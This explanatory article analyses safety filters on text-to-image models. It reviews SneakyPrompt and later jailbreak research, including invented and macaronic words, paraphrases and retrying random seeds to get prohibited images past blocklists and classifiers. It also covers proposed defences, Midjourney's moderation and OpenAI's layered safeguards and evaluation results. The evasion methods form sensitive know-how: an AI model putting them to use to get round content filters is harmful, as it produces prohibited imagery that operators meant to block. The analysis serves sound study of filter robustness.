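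The blocklist was the weakest filter. Almost any unlisted word gets past a blocklist, so the program needed little more than two queries to find one that also produced a suitable picture. These pictures also stayed closer to the originals. Yang and colleagues compared them with real prohibited images using the FID score, which measures the distance between two sets of images. Stable Diffusion without a filter scored 113, and unrelated pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. Pictures that got past the blocklist scored 129, compared with 184 for the text classifier and 187 for DALL·E 2. Some of the pictures that got past the stronger filters were therefore probably looser versions of what the prompt described.

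DALL·E 2 resisted best, but the bypass rate was still 57 per cent. Six earlier methods, some automated and some relying on handwritten prompts, had achieved 1 per cent at most. The number of queries also matters, because a user who needs about 24 attempts for one picture may collect a string of refusals that an operator can notice.

The blocklist stopped all 200 prompts in their original wording, its only perfect score, but this was due more to the prompts than to the list. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter based on the same public word list with three other collections of unsafe prompts. It let through 31, 9 and 46 per cent of the prompts without any rewording.

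Jiang and colleagues, three of whom also wrote SneakyPrompt, reran the older program on a newer generator. It still got past the blocklist every time. Its bypass rate against the same text classifier as before ranged from 46 to 88 per cent, depending on the collection, so the 78.84 per cent in the table is much less exact than it looks.

### Why some prompts keep working

A text filter judges only the prompt. If it accepts a prompt once, it will accept the same prompt every time until the operator changes the filter, which is why the blocklist and the text classifier both have 100 per cent in the last column. Such a prompt will work for every user who receives it, but the operator can also block that exact prompt for everyone as soon as they discover it.

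An image filter checks the generated picture, which changes from one attempt to the next because the generator starts from random noise. The noise depends on a number called the seed, which users of an online service often can't control. The same prompt may therefore produce one picture that the filter accepts and another that it blocks. In SneakyPrompt's tests, about 70 per cent of reused prompts got past the image-based filters. The randomness can also help users evade the filter, since a prompt that fails once may get through on another try.

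Every prompt that succeeded on DALL·E 2 worked again when reused, as expected if the system was filtering text. This fits the timing audit by Villa and colleagues, which pointed to a word list backed by a slower check on the prompt. DALL·E 2 may also have checked the images, but too leniently to stop these.

### Filter size

Yang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that filters with more learned parameters are more robust on every measure, both on first use and on reuse. The text classifier, the largest filter of known size, had the lowest bypass rate on Stable Diffusion, but the smallest learned filter, the classifier using CLIP embeddings, took the most queries to defeat. On reuse, the text classifier did no better than the blocklist, and the smallest learned filter did better than both.

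The parameter counts are also misleading. The figure of 0.2 million excludes the CLIP encoder that supplies the embeddings, which is far larger than the classifier. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter is counted as having no parameters, although it also depends on CLIP.

Even a neater pattern would have been weak evidence, because the comparison covered only a handful of filters that differed in much more than size. The text classifier learned from Reddit posts and classifies prompts, while the image classifiers learned from pictures and classify those. Isolating the effect of size would require training small and large versions of the same filter on the same examples. It is quite possible that larger filters are more robust, but this experiment can't show it.

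### Proposed defences

The most obvious defence against invented words is to refuse any prompt containing a word that is in no dictionary. Yang and colleagues suggested this in the first version of their paper, though they called it naive, and Millière had considered it a year earlier with a dictionary covering many languages. It would block "shksje" and "uccoisegeljaros", but also many harmless prompts, because people mistype words, as in "a lighthose in a storm", and use names that no dictionary lists.

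Blocking all non-English words doesn't stop even SneakyPrompt. For the published version of their paper, Yang and colleagues added a filter that did this and limited the program to common English words. The bypass rate against the blocklist stayed at 100 per cent, though the mean number of queries doubled to 4.51. Against the text classifier, the rate fell only from 78.84 to 73.61 per cent. The rule worked better against TextBugger, an older program that alters the spelling of words, whose bypass rate against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter fell from 100 to 36.38 per cent. A dictionary is a reasonable defence against misspellings, but it doesn't block paraphrases or substitutes made of ordinary words, such as "a small feathered animal singing in a tree" or "ketchup".

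Yang and colleagues also proposed comparing each token's embedding, rather than the whole sentence's, with those of forbidden concepts. They expected this to block SneakyPrompt but reported no test of it. It might catch a nonsense word whose embedding is close to that of "dog". It is less likely to help with "glucose", an ordinary word whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A threshold strict enough to block "glucose" would probably also block a chemistry student's legitimate prompts.

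If the filter is a trained model, the operator can add adversarial prompts to its training examples. This should help with similar prompts, although Yang and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could search again and find new ones. A more thorough remedy is to remove the unwanted concept from the generator's training data, so the model never learns to draw it. But Yang and colleagues noted that users could still turn to visual synonyms.

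Millière suggested checking the picture instead of the prompt, either with an image classifier or by finding the words that best match the picture and running a blocklist on those. The second method is attractive because it applies a list that operators can read and edit to the picture itself. A picture of a bird would match "bird" whether the prompt contained "robin", "uccoisegeljaros" or no reference to birds. However, the check would only be as good as the model that matches words to pictures.

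### Attacks published in 2026

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) later ran the test of macaronic words that Millière had not. Their paper, *MacPrompt*, reports that prompts using such words got past major filters up to 100 per cent of the time and produced prohibited images in up to 92 per cent of cases for sexual content and up to 90 per cent for violence. Jiang and colleagues got between 97 and 100 per cent of their rewritten prompts past the blocklist with a single attempt each. Invented words and automated tools may not be necessary. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 74.47 per cent using only ordinary language on generators including Google's Gemini.

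## Learned prompt and image classifiers

In May 2023, Midjourney replaced its word bans with a prompt classifier, which it called an AI moderator. The company described it as "much more intelligent and nuanced" than blocking words, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*.

A blocklist can only report a match or no match, while a trained classifier usually returns a score. For instance, the Moderation API returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, and accepts images as well as text, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). An operator can set a low threshold for the most serious categories and a higher one for the rest. But a refused user can't tell from a score which word to change, and the operator has no entry to delete when the refusal was a mistake.

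### An appeal to a stronger model

Midjourney's moderator ran a quick check on every prompt. If it refused one, the user could appeal to a more powerful model. This second review was "quite expensive", so Midjourney limited each user to 25 unsuccessful appeals a day.

The arrangement saves money because the stronger, more expensive model runs only when a user appeals a refusal. If the quick check refuses 2 per cent of a million prompts and users appeal half of those refusals, the stronger model judges 10,000 prompts instead of a million. Successful appeals don't count toward the daily limit, so a user with many wrongly refused harmless prompts never runs out of appeals, while someone testing prohibited prompts on the stronger model gets only 25 failures a day.

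Appeals can correct only false positives, because nobody appeals against an acceptance. A rule-breaking prompt that passes the quick check never reaches the stronger model. Appeals could also add a few misses, if the stronger model wrongly accepts a prompt that the quick check had refused. Midjourney said it hoped for "an almost 100% chance of getting innocent prompts through", which is a goal for false positives only.

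In their experiments with SneakyPrompt, Yang and colleagues ran a blocklist and a text classifier on the same prompts and found the classifier much harder to evade. This gives some idea of how much a classifier improves on a list, but it covers only deliberate evasion, and most users aren't trying to evade anything. A full comparison would also give both filters the same harmless prompts. A classifier's recall and false positive rate change with its threshold, unlike a blocklist's, so the fairest method is to choose the threshold at which the classifier refuses as many harmless prompts as the list does, and then compare their recall.

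### Bans on particular people

Midjourney continued to ban particular subjects after it had a classifier. In March 2024, it began blocking images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the US election. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes David Holz telling users that he didn't want to "spend all of my time trying to police political speech". Holz described the measure as temporary, according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*. Banning all images of the two men spares an operator from deciding which are satire and which are deception, a decision that is difficult even with a classifier.

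It isn't clear how Midjourney enforced the ban. When the news site GZERO asked for a picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands, Midjourney attributed the refusal to "our AI moderator", Nover reports. Associated Press journalists asked for the two men shaking hands at the beach and got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, followed by an abuse alert on their second attempt. The different messages for nearly the same request suggest that Midjourney was running two filters, perhaps a list of names alongside the classifier, but it may just have changed the wording between tests.

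The ban did not work well. Before it, the Center for Countering Digital Hate obtained election disinformation from Midjourney in 65 per cent of its attempts, compared with 41 per cent across all the generators it tested. *Midjourney AI produces misleading images of Biden and Trump* reports that, after the ban, the group still got misleading pictures of the two candidates in 50 per cent of test cases. In some cases, a trivial edit to a refused prompt was enough to get a picture. An edit that leaves the meaning unchanged should make little difference to a good classifier, so at least part of the ban probably depended on matching strings. ChatGPT's safeguards failed in only 3.3 per cent of the group's tests, but that overall figure includes tests on European politicians, so it may not be directly comparable with Midjourney's 50 per cent.

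Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* now prohibit images made for political campaigns or to influence an election. They also state that the service blocks some text and image inputs automatically, and that inputs that get through are not necessarily allowed. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, part of an archive of companies' terms, shows this wording still in place on 11 September 2026. The guidelines do not explain whether the automatic blocking uses a list, a classifier or both.

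### The layers of DALL·E 3

OpenAI kept its blocklists when it released DALL·E 3 in October 2023, but as one of five layers of safeguards. ChatGPT could decline to write a prompt for the image model. Classifiers checked the messages between ChatGPT and the user. The blocklists covered various categories and drew on OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2, its own search for new risks and the results from early users. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects in generic terms. Finally, classifiers checked the finished image.

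One of the lists contained the names of living artists, whose styles OpenAI did not want users to imitate. Blocklists work well for names because names vary less than descriptions.

In one of OpenAI's examples of prompt rewriting, a request for LeBron James as a jockey became a request for "a professional basketball player as a jockey". The user gets a picture instead of a refusal and may not notice that a safeguard changed the request. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* calls this "a stealth moderation system".

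OpenAI tested the combined layers on 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent of them, and the image generation component, which included the image classifier, refused another 29.0 per cent. About 0.7 per cent produced pictures of public figures, and the remaining 36.5 per cent produced pictures of something else. The safeguards worked well together, but these figures don't show how much the blocklist contributed.

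### Training the image classifier

An early version of DALL·E 3 generated a picture of a muscular, almost naked man from a prompt about someone enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park. The prompt contained nothing for a filter to block, so OpenAI needed a classifier that examined the picture. To train one, the company needed many pictures labelled as acceptable or "racy", its term for nudity and sexual content.

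At first, OpenAI labeled every training picture as unsafe if its text classifier had flagged the prompt that produced it. This took little work, but many of the labels were wrong because flagged prompts could still produce safe pictures. Training on those labels could teach an image classifier to flag safe pictures too.

OpenAI cleaned the labels with a Microsoft service that scores how likely a picture is to be racy. OpenAI found the service's yes-or-no output unreliable, so it checked a sample of 1,024 pictures by hand and used them to choose its own score threshold.

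Another problem was that some pictures were harmless except for one small area. OpenAI made training examples of these by pasting racy pictures into a fifth of the area of harmless ones. Trained only on these examples, the classifier could have learned to detect the pasted rectangle itself, so OpenAI also made a matching set in which the pasted picture was harmless.

The table shows the results as OpenAI added each improvement. "Alpha" and "eval1" are OpenAI's names for two of its test sets. The hard set consists of 64 unacceptable pictures, many of them offensive only in a small area.

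| Version of the classifier | Caught in alpha | False positives in eval1 | Caught in the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 73.5% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 16.9% | 10.9% |
| Cleaned labels | 89.8% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 92.5% | 10.6% | 48.4% |
| Pasted examples | 92.5% | 10.4% | 64.1% |
| Checking three parts of each picture | 93.9% | 10.4% | 78.1% |

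Cleaning the labels brought the largest drop in false positives, from 16.9 to 9.6 per cent, and raised the share of racy pictures caught in alpha. Better training settings raised that share about as much, so the labels were not the only weakness. Between the first and last versions, OpenAI more than halved the false positives, while the share of racy pictures caught in eval1 barely changed, from 88.9 to 88.1 per cent.

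OpenAI did not give a false positive rate for alpha, but its other results imply a minimum. It reported an AUC of 85.1 per cent for the version with pasted examples. The AUC is the average share of racy pictures caught across all possible false positive rates, from 0 to 100 per cent. Loosening a filter never reduces the share it catches. If the classifier caught 92.5 per cent at a false positive rate of *f*, it would catch at least that share at every higher rate, so

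$$0.851 \ge 0.925\,(1-f), \quad\text{which gives}\quad f \ge 0.08.$$

If both results come from the same pictures, the classifier blocked at least 8 per cent of the acceptable ones. The rate for ordinary pictures could be much lower if OpenAI filled alpha with borderline cases.

OpenAI also used the classifier to correct pictures. When it flagged one, the system resubmitted the prompt and used the classifier to steer denoising away from racy results. With DALL·E 3's safeguards at launch, 0.7 per cent of a set of innocent but leading prompts produced suggestive pictures. A corrected picture serves the user with the picnic prompt better than a refusal would.

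### How often the filters refuse harmless requests

OpenAI measured wrongful refusals more directly for the image generator it built into GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists several safeguards. The chat model can refuse a request, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and further checks run on the finished image, including one by a model trained to reason about policy. The addendum does not list a blocklist among them, though OpenAI still refused requests for the style of a living artist.

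With DALL·E, OpenAI had tried to prevent all pictures of public figures. Now it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, and tried to block only those that broke another rule, such as those against hateful or erotic images. OpenAI justified the change by the value of satire and other political speech. This policy needs filters that can judge what a picture shows a person doing, which a list of names can't do.

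For its first test, OpenAI used thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With only the prompt and image checks, the system produced prohibited output in 4.5 per cent of cases and wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced prohibited output to 2.9 per cent but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4 per cent. That increase would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because acceptable requests in a set like this tend to be borderline.

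On prompts meant to reflect real use, the same two versions wrongly refused only 0.4 and 0.7 per cent of acceptable requests, but their rates of prohibited output were higher than in the first test, at 7.1 and 6.8 per cent. This suggests that the filters missed a fair number of prohibited requests even when nobody was working hard to evade them. OpenAI had drawn these prompts from across its safety categories, so the figures don't mean that 7 per cent of everything users made broke the rules.

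### What each layer catches

For ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI published separate results for the prompt and image layers. It wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited images, generated the images, and graded each one by the consensus of ten model judgements. It then counted how many of the prohibited images each layer would have caught. It tested the standard "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request and can use tools such as web search.

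| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
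| Safe outputs, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In instant mode, the image layer was stronger than the prompt layer, but on its own it would have missed 87 prohibited images. The prompt layer caught 60 of those, leaving 27. If the two layers had failed independently, about 20 images would have passed both. The actual number was higher, so images that got past one layer were somewhat more likely to get past the other. In thinking mode, independent failures would have left 56 images, close to the actual 58.

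Thinking mode has a lower recall but almost the same share of safe outputs, because its image model produced far fewer prohibited images to begin with. The share of all images that were both prohibited and missed is

$$\frac{685}{3112}\times\frac{27}{685}\approx 0.9\%\quad\text{in instant mode and}\quad\frac{464}{6944}\times\frac{58}{464}\approx 0.8\%\quad\text{in thinking mode.}$$

OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones instead of drawing what they describe. The most blatant requests are probably the easiest for the model to make safe and also the easiest for a filter to catch. If so, the remaining prohibited images come from less obvious prompts, which would explain why the prompt layer's recall fell from 77.2 to 47.8 per cent. The thinking results are also less certain than the number of images suggests, because OpenAI ran the same prompts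 more than once to collect enough prohibited images. A few prompts could therefore account for many of the 58 misses.

The 99 per cent figures make the filters look better than they were, so recall is a better measure of them. With no filter, 78.0 per cent of the images in instant mode and 93.3 per cent in thinking mode would still have counted as safe, because the grader found nothing wrong with them.

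Recall in turn depends on the grader. OpenAI chose the prompts, built the filters and ran the grader. If the grader misses the same prohibited images as the image layer, those images count as safe. The evaluation also left out wrongful refusals, which OpenAI had reported the year before. The share of safe outputs would not have fallen even if the filters had blocked all 2,427 images that the grader accepted in instant mode.

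OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again in September 2026, as a baseline for the two models of Images 2.5. In that test, 1.64 per cent of the adversarial prompts led to a prohibited image that the safeguards would have missed, almost twice the 0.9 per cent for instant mode in April. The difference may come from the prompts, the grading or changes to the safeguards, so such percentages are not reliably comparable between evaluations. The newer models did slightly better in the September test, at 1.09 and 1.41 per cent, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a system card for Images 2.6, which the company released in November.

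The September results are broken down by category of harm, but not by prompt and image layer. For sexual content, the Images 2.5 model called Sunburst produced an acceptable picture for 10.4 per cent of the prompts, and the safeguards blocked 89.1 per cent. For hateful content, 87.7 per cent of the pictures were acceptable and the safeguards blocked 11.9 per cent. In both categories, prohibited images got through in about half a per cent of cases or less. But without the filters, about nine in ten of the sexual prompts would have produced a prohibited image, compared with about one in eight of the hateful ones.
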